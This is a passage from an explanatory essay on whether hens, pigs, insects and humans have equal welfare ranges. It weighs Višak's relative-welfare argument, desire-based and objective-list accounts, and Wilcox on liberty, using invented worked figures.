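Višak's main positive idea is that welfare is relative. Suppose a human could attain 100 units of good and has 80, while a hen could attain 10 and has 9. In absolute terms the human is far ahead. If welfare is instead the share of the attainable good that an individual actually has, the hen is better off, at 90% against 80%. Nobody can exceed 100%, so all sentient animals have the same maximum. (Equal ranges also require equal minimums, which follow if misery is likewise a share of the worst that the animal could suffer.)

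Višak thinks the most plausible theories other than hedonism already imply that all sentient animals have the same welfare range. One of her examples is a desire theory from Peter Sandøe, on which an animal's welfare at a time depends on how closely its situation, as the animal sees it, matches its preferences. An animal with three desires, all satisfied, would then be as well off as a person with three hundred desires, all satisfied. Fischer and Timmerman think this misreads Sandøe. In their view, he was describing how to tell how close an individual comes to its own maximum welfare, and he took no position on whether some individuals have higher maximums than others.

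Višak herself has favoured the philosopher Daniel Haybron's self-fulfilment account, on which welfare consists of emotional flourishing and success in projects tied to one's identity. Haybron tentatively adds bodily goods such as health and vitality. In *The Applicability of the Self-Fulfillment Account of Welfare to Nonhuman Animals*, Višak and Jonathan Balcombe (2013) asked whether this account could be true of animals too. A surprising amount of it can, since some birds take on the role of helper at another pair's nest, and individual sticklebacks are consistently bold or shy. But a newborn baby has no moral character, and a stickleback presumably has no conception of how its life is going. Višak and Balcombe propose leaving out any aspect of the self that does not apply to a given individual.

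The proposal lets Haybron's theory cover babies and fish, as intended, but it gives less support to EQU. A theory covers a stickleback if it assigns the fish some level of welfare, which it could do by scoring the aspects the fish lacks as zero. The maximums are equal only if those aspects are instead dropped from the total the fish could attain, and the need to cover babies and fish gives no reason to prefer dropping them.

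Measuring welfare as a share also has a strange consequence, which Fischer and Timmerman illustrate with the case of Elderly Eileen. Eileen has many strong and complex desires, and all of them are satisfied except a very faint desire for the Phoenix Suns to win the NBA championship, which they will never do in her lifetime. A pill would make her faintly want them to lose instead, but it would also remove all her other desires and her ability to have them again.

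If Eileen starts with 1,000 desires, the pill takes her from 999 satisfied out of 1,000 (99.9%) to one out of one (100%). On a relative desire theory, she should take it for her own sake, which is very hard to believe. Weighting the desires by strength doesn't help, because even the faintest frustrated desire keeps her below 100%. Replacing desires with achievements or friendships doesn't help either, since an individual's share of any good can rise simply because less of it is attainable.

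Višak and Balcombe had already accepted something close to this. On their proposal, losing the potential for some aspect of self-fulfilment is not in itself a harm, because only the remaining aspects then count. They make an exception for a loss so great that the individual no longer exists in the relevant sense. The exception might cover Eileen's pill, but it would not cover a milder pill that removed the wish about the Suns and a third of her other desires.

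A defender of EQU could avoid the problem by measuring each individual's welfare against what members of their species can attain. Perfectionists often assess flourishing this way. Eileen would then count as very badly off after taking the pill. But so would a contented person with a severe cognitive disability, no matter how well their life went by their own standards. Višak and Balcombe's proposal avoids this implication because it measures welfare against what the individual, rather than the species, can attain.

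The argument from relative welfare therefore works only for someone who already holds a relative theory and can accept its drawbacks. Such theories are not eccentric. Rethink Priorities' *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results* includes perfectionism with species-specific standards, and desire theories that measure welfare by the percentage of desires satisfied, among the theories that seem to imply equal ranges. It notes that nobody designed them to do so. EQU fits much less well with a desire theory that adds up satisfied desires by number and strength, or with an objective list theory on which deeper friendship and greater knowledge make a life better without limit. It also conflicts with Mill's hedonism, since a hen cannot have the higher pleasures.

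### What animal welfare scientists measure

Višak also argues that EQU more naturally fits how animal welfare scientists talk. When they assess animals by the Five Freedoms, they do not say that cows are capable of higher welfare than hens, and that a hen with all five is therefore worse off than a cow with all five.

Fischer and Timmerman reply that these scientists advise people on how to keep animals, so they need to compare one hen's life with another's, but not hens with cows. Fischer and Timmerman also see no reason to defer to the scientists about what welfare fundamentally is.

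Višak's appeal to welfare science also fails because welfare scientists' measurements are equally compatible with equal and unequal welfare ranges. Finding that a caged hen is halfway between neutral and her worst possible state does not show how bad that worst state is. *Dimensions of animal wellbeing* (Dung 2023) makes a similar point about preference tests, which can show which of two conditions an animal prefers but not whether it is better off than an animal of another species. A bee in the best state possible for a bee might still be worse off than a chimpanzee.

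### The evolution of pleasure and pain

Relative scales do little to support equal welfare ranges if hedonism is true. An animal that can feel only faint pleasures has little pleasure even at its maximum. Višak therefore needs a separate argument that no sentient species has only faint feelings, and she tries to base one on evolution.

Višak describes pleasure and pain as a "rough and ready aid" for picking actions that keep an animal alive and its body in balance. If a hen is too hot, her feelings steer her towards whichever of her options, such as staying in the sun or walking to the shade, is better for her own survival. Because every sentient animal faces choices of this kind, Višak concludes that it would make no sense for one species to have feelings that run only from mildly pleasant to mildly unpleasant while another's run from ecstasy to agony.

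Fischer and Timmerman reply by comparing owls with naked mole rats. Both have eyes because seeing is useful, but an owl sees extremely well and a mole rat can do little more than tell light from dark. Evolution does not generally give different species equally useful versions of a capacity, so the fact that feelings serve the same function across species is no reason to expect them to be equally intense. Višak's argument has another gap. If feelings only have to rank the options open to an animal, weak feelings would do this as well as strong ones, and species could differ for other reasons in how intense their feelings can be.

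A more modest claim is easier to defend. Rethink Priorities, in a text written by Fischer himself, argues that a hedonist should not be surprised if chickens and humans turn out to have the same range, though it does not claim that they do. Its best evidence is that, across species, the worst pains come from things like bodily damage, hunger and thirst, and the greatest pleasures from things like food, sex and play. If human intelligence had made new levels of intensity useful, we would expect people's most intense feelings to be connected with using that intelligence. For example, neglecting a task that will secure next year's food might be agonising. People may feel bad about neglecting such a task, but not nearly as bad as they feel when they break a leg.

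Greater intelligence might add steps to an animal's welfare scale without moving the scale's ends, which Henry Shevlin calls the compression hypothesis. According to the expansion hypothesis, greater intelligence moves the ends further apart. Which hypothesis is true remains an open question.

Faria is more sympathetic to Višak than Fischer and Timmerman are, and thinks Višak makes a strong case. But Faria thinks Višak should have said more about intensity in her book, since species differ in their nervous systems and in their emotional and social complexity, and sensitivity to pain varies considerably even among humans. Faria cites Schukraft's report on this, but the report does not clearly favour either side. Its finding that cognitive sophistication has mixed effects on intensity fits EQU reasonably well, while its finding that emotional complexity generally goes with a wider range favours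 DIF. Višak's evolutionary argument therefore does not establish that ranges are equal, but equality remains a serious possibility under hedonism.

Many people will still find it absurd that a hen could suffer as intensely as they can. Rethink Priorities gives some reasons to distrust this reaction, including an experiment by Bratanova and colleagues. Participants who learned that people in Papua New Guinea hunt a local marsupial for food judged it less likely to be able to suffer than those who didn't. People who eat chicken may underestimate chickens in the same way. This weakens an objection to EQU, but it isn't evidence that EQU is true.

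### What equal ranges would change

The move from a conventional cage to a cage-free barn, which removes a quarter of the hen's negative range, shows what is at stake in practice. With both ranges symmetrical around neutral, the DALYs averted per hen-year are 0.25 multiplied by the hen's relative welfare range:

| | Range of 1 | Range of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALYs averted per hen-year | 0.25 | 0.075 |
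| Hen-years equal to one DALY | 4 | 13.3 |
| DALYs averted by 100 hen-years | 25 | 7.5 |

Suppose, using invented figures, that $1,000 can either keep 100 hens in the barn instead of the cage for a year or avert 10 DALYs through a health charity. The hen reform is the better buy if hens have a welfare range of 1 and the worse buy if it is 0.3, with the two equal at 0.4. A donor facing this choice would need to know whether Višak is right. But few donors are in this position if Karnofsky's estimate for hen campaigns is anywhere near correct, because cutting the range from 1 to 0.3 would lower his figure from 10,000 times the value of the top health charities to 3,000 times.

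EQU makes more difference for smaller animals. It gives every sentient animal a welfare range of 1, so an animal's expected range equals the probability that it is sentient. On the 2023 figures, EQU would raise the expected range of black soldier flies from 0.044 to roughly 0.29, a nearly sevenfold increase. For chickens, it would raise it from about 0.33 to 0.88, which is less than threefold.

Višak discusses an objection based on the huge number of insects. If an insect can be as well off as a person, it might seem that we should welcome climate change wherever it leads to more insects. She replies that the objection needs several further assumptions, including that creating a happy insect is a benefit. Drawing on Ralf Bader, she argues that existing cannot be better for an individual than never existing, so there is no reason to create happy insects. Faria suggests an answer that doesn't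 depend on this view. Insects produce vast numbers of offspring, most of which soon die of causes such as starvation, predation or disease, so more insects would probably mean more misery.

Equal ranges do not imply that a hen's life and a human's are equally worth saving. In *Tatjana Višak's "Capacity for Welfare across Species"* (2023), a short piece about her book, Višak defends what she calls the total-duration view, on which an animal that lives longer has a greater capacity for lifetime welfare. She grants that people drawn to EQU, who measure welfare at a time relative to the species, may prefer to measure lifespan that way too, but she thinks the total-duration view is more plausible even for them. On this view, a person with decades of good life ahead has more to lose than an equally well-off hen with a few years left.

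## Desire accounts: ranges measured by what an individual wants

If welfare consists in getting what one wants, an individual is at its best when it has everything it wants and at its worst when it has none of it. Its welfare range is the distance between those two states, with strong desires counting for more than weak ones. The Moral Weight Project's estimates assume hedonism, so they do not measure this distance. Rethink Priorities expects desire-based ranges to vary between species, because some animals probably have richer and more complex desires than others. How much they vary depends on how one adds desires up.

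### Adding up desires

The simplest formula multiplies the strength of each desire by how far it is satisfied, then adds the results:

welfare = (s₁ × f₁) + (s₂ × f₂) + … + (sₙ × fₙ)

Here s is the strength of a desire, and f is how fully it is satisfied, from −1 (completely frustrated) to 1 (completely satisfied). If the strengths of an individual's desires add up to S, its welfare can run from −S to S, so its range is 2S.

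Take an invented hen with three desires, for food, a nest and a dust bath, with strengths of 8, 6 and 4. They total 18, so her range is 36. An invented woman has twenty desires. Four have a strength of 10 (she wants her children to do well, for example), six have a strength of 5, and ten are minor wants with a strength of 2, such as a window seat on the train. Her total is 90 and her range is 180, which gives the hen a relative range of 0.2. That result assumes that a unit of strength means the same in both of them, and that having more desires widens the range. Other assumptions give other answers:

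| How desires count | Hen's range | Woman's range | Hen's relative range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute strengths, summed | 36 | 180 | 0.2 |
| Absolute strengths, averaged | 12 | 9 | 1.33 |
| Strengths relative to one's strongest desire, summed | 4.5 | 18 | 0.25 |
| Strengths as shares of one's own total | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Averaging gives the hen the wider range because the woman's minor desires pull her average down. The woman could then widen her range just by no longer caring about window seats, which is hard to believe. Measuring desires as shares of each individual's total gives everyone the same range, but it implies that Elderly Eileen should take the pill that removes nearly all her desires.

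Summing avoids these problems but requires a way to count desires. A woman who wants a good dinner might have one desire or one for each course. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, explains that most desire theorists count only what people want for its own sake, because someone who wants snow in the mountains only for a planned ski trip gains nothing from the snow if the trip falls through. Many human desires are for means, such as catching a bus to keep a job to pay the rent, so a raw count of desires probably exaggerates the gap between humans and hens.

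The formula also makes every range symmetrical, because it counts frustrating a desire as exactly as bad as satisfying it is good. Some philosophers instead treat aversion as a separate attitude, an approach Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, finds natural. Desires would then set the top of the range and aversions the bottom. If a hen's aversions are stronger than her desires, most of her range would lie below neutral, which would raise the value of getting her out of a cage.

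### When a satisfied desire counts

A welfare range applies to a particular time, but many desires are about other times. Heathwood imagines someone who wants for years to go skydiving on their 40th birthday, then loses the desire as the day approaches. Jumping anyway would satisfy the old desire, but it does not seem to be in the person's interest. R. M. Hare concluded that only desires about what is happening now count. Dale Dorsey suggests instead that satisfying an old desire benefits the person retroactively, at the time they had it. If Dorsey is right, where someone stands in their range today can depend on events years from now, so nobody can measure their position yet.

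The choice affects comparisons between species because humans have many desires about the future. Suppose 60 of the woman's 90 units come from these desires, while all the hen's desires concern the present. Under Hare's rule, the woman's total falls to 30 and the hen's relative range rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

Desire theorists also disagree about whether people must know that they have got what they wanted for it to benefit them. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, treats this kind of requirement as one of the most important choices in specifying the theory. In Parfit's example, a man on a train tells you he is seriously ill, and you hope he recovers. He does, but you never find out. It seems odd that his recovery makes your own life go better. Counting only the satisfactions people know about would avoid this result. It would also narrow the human range, since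 people care about many distant things that they never hear of again. But it would imply that a secret affair does not harm a spouse who never finds out and whose life it does not otherwise affect.

### Kinds of desire

In the thinnest sense, wanting something means being disposed to try to get it. Heathwood and L. W. Sumner doubt that satisfying this kind of desire is enough to benefit anyone. Suppose you would love the last slice of pizza but leave it out of politeness. You did what you were most disposed to do, yet you seem to have given something up. Sumner and Heathwood explain this by counting only desires for things a person finds attractive or looks forward to. Heathwood suggests that this may also account for the case of Parfit's addict, who seeks the drug every morning without finding it appealing.

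Michael St. Jules divides desires differently in *Welfare and moral weights*, a series of essays on comparing humans with other animals. Felt desires, such as hunger, craving and fear, draw attention towards something the individual wants to get or avoid. Belief-like preferences are judgements about what is good or bad, for example that a 10% risk of dying tomorrow is better than a lifetime of severe pain. Some are about one's life as a whole. The two kinds of desire can conflict, as when an addict craves a drug but thinks it would be better to stop.

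### Which animals have them

St. Jules argues that many animals have at least simple versions of all these. Felt desires are the easiest case, since hunger and fear seem to direct an animal's attention much as they direct ours. The argument for belief-like preferences is more controversial. On some accounts of belief, believing that something is bad means representing it negatively and being moved to avoid it. Pain does both, so an animal in pain may be judging that something is bad. Such a judgement would not need language. In an example from Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat towards an oak, doesn't see the cat swerve into a maple, and barks up at the oak. We naturally say the dog thinks the cat is in the oak.

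One could also require the ability to recognise a bad state as the same kind of state when its cause changes. Carey and Fry (1995) tested something close to this in pigs. They used a drug to make the pigs anxious and rewarded them with food for pressing one lever repeatedly when anxious and alternating between two levers otherwise. The pigs then made the same distinction when something other than the drug made them anxious. In similar experiments, rats treated the effects of an anxiety-inducing drug as similar to those of meeting a predator, losing to a rival male or being unable to move.

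These results are suggestive, but an animal might distinguish the states without being aware of them, just as people can respond to images that flash by too quickly to consciously see. Anxiety is also only one way of feeling bad. St. Jules found no studies of whether animals group anxiety with pain, hunger or disgust. Grouping them would be better evidence of a general concept of badness.

St. Jules gives a 40–90% probability that mammals generally have belief-like preferences and a 30–80% probability that birds do, but calls such numbers fairly arbitrary. Much of the uncertainty is about what counts as a belief-like preference. St. Jules gives a 30–80% chance that conscious feelings and felt desires are enough, in which case almost every animal that has them would have belief-like preferences, and more experiments on rats would do little to narrow that range.

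### Judgements about a whole life

Some theorists hold that wellbeing depends only on a person's judgement of how their life is going overall. Social scientists measure this by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. Plant (2020), in *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?*, argues that this life satisfaction theory is the same as the desire theory Parfit called "global", which counts only desires about one's life or a large part of it. The attraction of both is that individuals decide what makes their own lives go well. If a struggling artist would be happier as an accountant but judges the artist's life to be better, then on both theories she is better off as an artist.

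Plant objects that the theory leaves too few welfare subjects, meaning individuals whose lives can go well or badly for them. Judging a whole life requires choosing standards and then weighing its different parts together. Plant thinks this takes at least self-awareness, and suggests recognising oneself in a mirror as a first test. Great apes, dolphins and elephants have passed it, while giant pandas and sea lions have failed. If a dog cannot judge its life, its welfare and welfare range would be undefined rather than zero, just as someone without a bank account has no balance. Setting the dog on fire would then not make it worse off, which Plant considers unacceptable.

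One response is that welfare is life satisfaction for humans and happiness for other animals. But then, at some point in human evolution, a parent whose welfare consisted in happiness would have had a child whose welfare consisted in life satisfaction, although their minds were almost the same. Another response is to ask how satisfied the dog would be if it could judge its life. Plant replies that such a dog would be a very different creature, and that we could just as well imagine a version of Mount Everest that judges its existence.

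St. Jules suggests that an animal's overall judgement of its life might just be how it feels now. A person with severe amnesia might judge their life in the same way, having little else to go on. This would make hens welfare subjects, but it would also make the theory hard to distinguish, for hens, from hedonism or a theory of felt desires.

Life satisfaction is also an awkward basis for welfare ranges among those who can judge their own lives. Plant points out that if a person's own judgement settles how well their life is going, they can reach the maximum simply by deciding that it is going perfectly. A scale from 0 to 10 gives everyone who uses it the same range of possible answers, but this doesn't show that their welfare ranges are equal.

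A more moderate view counts animals' desires but gives priority to preferences that an individual endorses on reflection, such as a person's considered wish to live through the decades ahead. A hen running from a fox, by contrast, presumably has no thought of next year. In *Desire theories of welfare and nonhuman animals*, St. Jules observes that if reflective preferences always take priority, animals might as well not count, because their desires would only break ties. Avoiding this requires allowing trade-offs between the two kinds of preference.

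St. Jules defends such trade-offs by arguing that reflection has to start from felt judgements. A person without any would have nothing to weigh up, so it would be odd to dismiss the felt judgements of animals. This is a good reason to count a hen's desires, but it does not show that reflection adds nothing. Someone who thinks it adds a great deal can still give extra weight to a considered wish to live. This would favour life-saving charities less than one might expect, though, because many of the people bed nets save are small children who have not yet formed such a wish.

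### Measuring strength across species

Even if a hen and a woman have desires of the same kind, using the formula requires an estimate of how strong those desires are. One method is to compare how much suffering each would accept to get what she wants. Many people would accept intense suffering for their children or for a cause, and St. Jules guesses in *Animals matter a lot on non-hedonic views* that other animals would not accept as much for anything. If aversion to one's own suffering is the common unit, human desires will often be much stronger in that unit.

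However, this unit may differ in size between individuals. Some people can endure pain because their beliefs or self-control help them discount it. An animal that cannot do this may have a stronger aversion to its own suffering, which would make its other desires look weak by comparison. Among humans, the method also gives the most weight to fanatics who would suffer anything for their goal, which is an unwelcome result. Measuring against the desire for food instead would be just as arbitrary, and one generally cannot hold several human reference points fixed at once.

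Attention is a more promising measure for felt desires. A desire is stronger the more it draws attention, or the harder it makes it to think about something else. But a frightened hen may give a fox all of her attention, and it is unclear whether all of a hen's attention equals all of a human's. Larger brains might have an advantage if the number of things attention can hold matters. St. Jules expects the advantage from extra neurons to diminish as their number grows, and thinks there is a substantial chance that the number doesn't matter. Attention is also a poor measure of considered preferences, since a parent may rarely think about wanting their child to outlive them and still want it more than almost anything else.

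Motivational force, or how strongly a desire drives behaviour, is easier to observe. But it is a misleading measure of desire for people with locked-in syndrome, who can barely move but may want things as much as anyone. It also depends on what else the individual wants. A desire controls behaviour if it is stronger than competing desires, so if all of one hen's desires were a tenth as strong as another's, the two hens would still make the same choices.

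St. Jules sketches a way to connect human and animal scales despite this. For humans, researchers could use EQ-5D, a health questionnaire that covers pain, mobility, self-care, usual activities and anxiety or depression. Holding the other answers constant would show how much people want to be rid of pain itself, apart from their desire to do the activities it prevents. For animals, researchers would infer the relative strengths of desires from the animals' choices. A multiplier would then convert one scale into the other.

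Suppose, with invented numbers, that being free of severe pain is worth 40 units to a human, and a hen's choices show that she wants a nest half as much as that freedom. The value of the nest then depends on a multiplier, the strength of her aversion to the pain relative to a human's. If her aversion is as strong, the multiplier is 1 and the nest is worth 20 units. If it is a tenth as strong, the nest is worth 2. No amount of data on hens or humans determines the multiplier, and St. Jules accepts that it may be fairly arbitrary.

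If there is no fact about whose desires are stronger, one could set everyone's welfare range, or the typical spread of their welfare, to be equal. St. Jules expects this to favour animal charities, which help far more individuals per dollar. But this rule is a way to proceed without a comparison, and is not evidence that a hen wants anything as much as a person does. St. Jules also argues that comparisons become vaguer the more two individuals differ. If so, even someone who knew everything about hens might only be able to place their desire-based range within a wide interval.

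### Desires without consciousness

The individuals discussed so far have all been conscious. Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford argue that desire theorists have no reason to require consciousness. People want many things they are not currently thinking about, such as a holiday they hope to take one day. If desires need not involve consciousness, and satisfying them is good for whoever has them, then a being with no conscious experience could have welfare and therefore a welfare range.

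Andreas Mogensen thinks this argument proceeds too quickly. Corporations arguably have aims and act on them, but it is hard to believe that a corporation matters for its own sake. Like Sumner and Heathwood, he counts only desires that involve attraction, which he takes to involve a positive emotion or similar state, or at least a disposition to have one. Corporations have no emotions, so their aims don't count. Whether an unconscious being could have welfare then depends on whether emotions can be unconscious.

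There is some evidence that emotions can be unconscious. Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces did not change how participants said they felt, but they changed how much of a lemon-lime drink the thirsty ones poured and drank. Critics reply that the faces may have caused conscious feelings too slight or brief to report. And even if the reactions were unconscious, they were so weak that we can learn little from them about whether unconscious emotions matter for welfare.

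For a stronger case, Mogensen uses Kagan's thought experiment about robots that have families and make art but lack consciousness. A scientist is about to cut open a small robot when its mother rushes up, pleading and angry. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong to continue, and that the robots matter because they are agents with preferences. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong but thinks the reason is the robots' emotions, since breaking up a corporation prompts no such reaction. He admits that the case deserves limited weight, because readers may be unable to imagine desperate pleading without also imagining conscious distress.

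Mogensen gives at least modest credence to the claim that emotional desires could matter without consciousness. He is much more confident that desires count only if they involve something like emotion. On that view, the desires of a conscious being that pursues goals but feels nothing about them wouldn't count, although he allows that such a being might matter for some other reason.

The argument matters for insects, whose consciousness is in doubt. When researchers repeatedly passed a shadow like a predator's over fruit flies, the flies moved and hopped more and took tens of seconds to calm down. Flies given diazepam, which reduces anxiety in people, were more willing to explore open spaces. If unconscious emotions count, a desire-based estimate for flies should be multiplied by the probability that they have emotions, which may be higher than the probability that they are conscious. St.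 Jules instead assumes that a desire counts only if it is conscious or could become so.

Mogensen also considers artificial systems. Many theories of emotion hold that emotions involve sensing changes in one's body. Language models such as ChatGPT typically have no body to sense, so on these theories they would lack the desires that matter for welfare even if they showed signs of consciousness. But he notes that these theories may describe only how emotions arise in living things, and so may not apply to machines.

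## Objective list accounts and the separate idea of moral status

Objective list theorists measure a hen's welfare range by which goods she can have, and how much of each, whether or not she wants them. They don't need to know how badly she wants a nest, but they still have to say how much friendship is worth compared with pleasure or knowledge.

### Adding up the list

In *Welfare*, Heathwood (2010) gives a first attempt at a list of happiness, knowledge, friendship, freedom, rational activity, creative activity and being respected. Each item can add only a limited amount to an individual's welfare at any one time. Many items also have a bad counterpart that reduces welfare, as pain does for pleasure and betrayal for friendship. An item's span is the distance between the most it can add and the most it can take away, and the welfare range is the sum of the spans.

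The example below uses a list with only three items. The pleasure figures roughly follow the hedonist estimates for pigs and carp, assuming that both are sentient. The other figures are invented.

| | Human | Pig | Carp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and pain | -50 to 50 | -25 to 25 | -20 to 20 |
| Friendship and betrayal | -30 to 70 | -10 to 30 | 0 to 5 |
| Knowledge and deception | -10 to 90 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 5 |
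| Total | -90 to 210 | -35 to 65 | -20 to 30 |
| Welfare range | 300 | 100 | 50 |
| Relative to the human | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Each item has a span of 100 for the human, so the three count equally. The pig can reach 0.5 of the human span for pleasure, 0.4 for friendship and 0.1 for knowledge, and its relative range is the average of these. Changing the weights changes the result, even though the animals stay the same:

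| Weight on pleasure, friendship, knowledge | Pig | Carp |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Putting more weight on knowledge lowers both animals' scores, while putting more weight on friendship mostly lowers the carp's. The pig's score stays between 0.1 and 0.5 whatever the weights, because a weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest components.

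It is unclear where the weights should come from. Heathwood points out that a complete theory seems to need a single scale, on which reading a newspaper article might be worth exactly as much as the freedom gained from a higher speed limit. Some philosophers doubt that there are facts about how such different goods compare. If they are right, we can still say that the pig's range is narrower than the human's, since its span is smaller for every item. But an octopus that knows more than a pig and has no friends would have a range neither wider nor narrower than the pig's. Jean Kazez raises a similar doubt about ranking a bower bird's artistry, a crow's intelligence and a wolf's sociability.

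Adding the spans also assumes that an individual can be at the top, or the bottom, of every item at once. Someone in the worst possible pain may be unable to take in that a friend has betrayed them, so the sum is an upper bound on the range. Some philosophers hold a hybrid theory, on which friendship or knowledge benefits a person only if they also enjoy or want it. In that case, the items cannot simply be added.

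Objective lists tend to name more goods than bads, so more of each welfare range lies above neutral than below it. In the example, 70% of the human range and 65% of the pig's are above neutral. Suppose a reform removes a quarter of the pig's negative range, and a healthy human year is at the top of the human range. If only pleasure and pain count, the reform averts 6.25 ÷ 50 = 0.125 DALYs per pig-year. With the full list, it averts 8.75 ÷ 210 = 0.042, a third as much. The full list lowers the pig's range relative to the human's only from 0.5 to 0.33, which would have given 0.083 on symmetrical scales. The asymmetry halves that figure because a smaller share of the pig's range is below neutral and a larger share of the human range is above it.

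### Ranges based on an animal's nature

Perfectionists choose the items on the list by asking what develops an individual's nature. For humans this might be contemplation, as on one reading of Aristotle. For animals, Bernard Rollin and Martha Nussbaum appeal to something like a *telos*, the way of life natural to the animal's kind. A hen's welfare range would then run from a life that thwarts all her natural activities to one in which she forages, perches and dust-bathes freely. In *Philosophical Debate on the Nature of Well-Being*, Appleby and Sandøe (2002) connect this approach with the views, common in animal welfare science, that animals should live natural lives and that an animal's welfare consists in how well it functions.

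The theory leaves open whether to measure how much an individual develops or what fraction of its nature it fulfils. Measuring amounts favours species with more complex natures, while measuring fractions gives every species the same range, as Višak proposes.

Wilcox (2022), in *The Harm of Desire Modification in Non-Human Animals*, objects that perfectionists treat each animal as a mere example of its species, when what is good for an animal also depends on its history and temperament. Wilcox mentions a wild polar bear that regularly played with a sled dog, which polar bears would normally treat as prey. Playing with dogs is not part of a polar bear's natural way of life, but it is hard to see why it would be any worse for this bear than playing with another bear.

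### Whether lists widen the gap

The argument that objective lists widen the gap between humans and other animals rests on differences in their capacities. Jeff McMahan argues that an individual's cognitive and emotional capacities limit the kinds and levels of well-being it can reach. A pig presumably cannot be wise, act from moral principle or appreciate a symphony, so each such item on the list adds only to the human's total. Humans also seem able to have more of the goods that both can have. Kagan thinks that people have deeper relationships and more valuable knowledge than mice do, which is why he expects even someone who gives mice equal moral status to save a drowning person before a drowning mouse.

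This reasoning fits what many people want for those they love. Few parents would want their child to have a contented life with the mind of a pig, even if it contained as much pleasure as an ordinary human life. Mill tried to explain such judgements by ranking some pleasures above others. A list theorist can say more directly that the child would miss out on goods other than pleasure.

However, much depends on how one describes the items. If the good is understanding theories, a pig has none of it, but if it is knowing one's surroundings, a pig might have half as much as a person. One could likewise replace "friendship" with "social bonds" and "achievement" with "competence". Philosophers mostly wrote their lists with humans in mind, so humans unsurprisingly do well on them. A list could even include goods that only other animals can have, though philosophers have rarely, if ever, proposed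 any.

Many people may also be unable to benefit from some of the goods on the list. Heathwood imagines someone who finds intellectual activity hollow and is much happier doing carpentry and playing softball. It is hard to believe that studying organic chemistry for its own sake would improve this person's life. If knowledge benefits only people who care about it, the average human range is narrower than a list of human accomplishments suggests.

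Animals also do many things that resemble items on the list. *Animal agency* (Wemelsfelder 2025), a review written to inform Scottish policy on farm animals, describes animals as motivated to explore, play and learn, to make decisions about their daily lives, and to live in partnership with other animals and humans. But a hedonist can say that play is good for a piglet because it is fun, and a desire theorist can say it is good because the piglet wants to play. Without a philosophical argument, evidence of motivation doesn't show that play or choice is good for an animal apart from pleasure and desire.

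### Wilcox's argument from liberty

Wilcox (2021), in *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, argues against the popular view that freedom is good for animals only because it helps them get what they want. In one example, a horse called Florence lives on a nature reserve where a ranger plans every minute of her day so that all the desires that matter for her welfare are regularly satisfied. Florence never chooses what to eat, when to run or which horses to spend time with. If only satisfied desires matter, nothing is missing from her life, and if the ranger also chooses better than she would, he even ought to run her life this way.

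Wilcox thinks we would reject this treatment for a human who, like Florence, cannot reflect on what kind of life to lead. James, a severely autistic man in residential care, loves playing Jenga but sometimes chooses to sit alone, which satisfies him much less. He also has a strong desire to do as he is told. On a desire theory, his support worker could therefore raise his welfare by telling him he has to play, but Wilcox thinks this would be wrong. Similarly, in England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets carers deprive someone who lacks capacity of their liberty only to keep them alive or protect them from serious harm.

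Wilcox argues that having liberty is having the opportunity to determine the course of one's own life, and that this is good in itself. Determining the course of one's life doesn't seem to require a conception of a good life. Two people might get up each day and do whatever appeals to them, usually watching television or seeing friends. One could make a life plan but never thinks of it, while the other has an intellectual disability and couldn't make one. It would be odd to say that only the first determines the course of her life. Wilcox compares the second person to a builder without an architect, who places a brick here and a lintel there and ends up with a building nobody designed.

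Animals also choose where to sleep, what to eat and whom to avoid. Wilcox concludes that liberty is good for them too, unless their choices differ from the second person's in some morally relevant way. An adequate theory of animal welfare would then need to list at least two goods, liberty and whatever makes up the animal's subjective welfare. On this view, an owner who stopped a dog from eating grass would be doing something bad for the dog, even if the stomach ache it avoided exactly offset the pleasure it missed.

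The argument moves too quickly from what is wrong to what is harmful. Perhaps the support worker wrongs James by manipulating him without making his life go any worse. Wilcox says that disrespecting an agent in this way harms them, but someone who thinks that welfare depends only on experience or desire will deny that. Florence's case is also hard to judge, because a horse that never chose anything would probably be bored, and readers may be responding to the boredom. Still, people who already think that James loses something by being manipulated need to explain why Florence doesn't.

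Even if Wilcox is right, the gap between humans and other animals may not shrink. Wilcox accepts that individuals who cannot reflect on their lives determine those lives less than individuals who can. Suppose we add liberty to the three-item list, with a span of 100 for the human. If the pig's span for liberty is 60, its relative range rises from 0.33 to 160 ÷ 400 = 0.40. If the pig's span is 20, its relative range falls to 120 ÷ 400 = 0.30. A new item narrows the gap only if the animal's span for that item, as a fraction of the human's, is larger than its relative range on the existing list.

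Adding liberty to the list could still make farm reforms more valuable. A caged hen has almost no choices, so counting liberty may place her current welfare lower in her range. The lack of choice would then reduce her welfare even if she had grown used to the cage.

### One theory for every species, or several

Wilcox applies the same list to horses and humans, which fits invariabilism, the view that one theory of welfare is true of every individual who can have welfare. According to Wilcox, most moral philosophers think that no list theory is true of animals, even if one is true of humans. Someone who thinks a list theory is true of humans but not of animals is a variabilist. Woodard (2012), in *Classifying theories of welfare*, defines variabilism as the view that what makes up welfare, when described informatively, differs between individuals, and suggests that this view comes naturally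 to people who think about several species. For instance, Bruckner (2021), in *Human and Animal Well‐Being*, develops a desire theory for animals and contrasts it with his desire theory for humans.

Variabilism has some intuitive appeal. Richard Kraut observes that flying unimpeded is good for birds, and nobody thinks it is good for fish. But an invariabilist can say that moving freely is good for both, or that both benefit from the food and safety it brings. Invariabilism also doesn't require every animal to be capable of every good, so friendship can be on the list for octopuses even if no octopus ever has a friend.

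Woodard's distinction between which things are good for an individual and why they are good also removes some of the disagreement. A perfectionist can say that contemplation is good for a person and rooting in soil is good for a pig for the same reason, which is that each activity fulfils the individual's nature.

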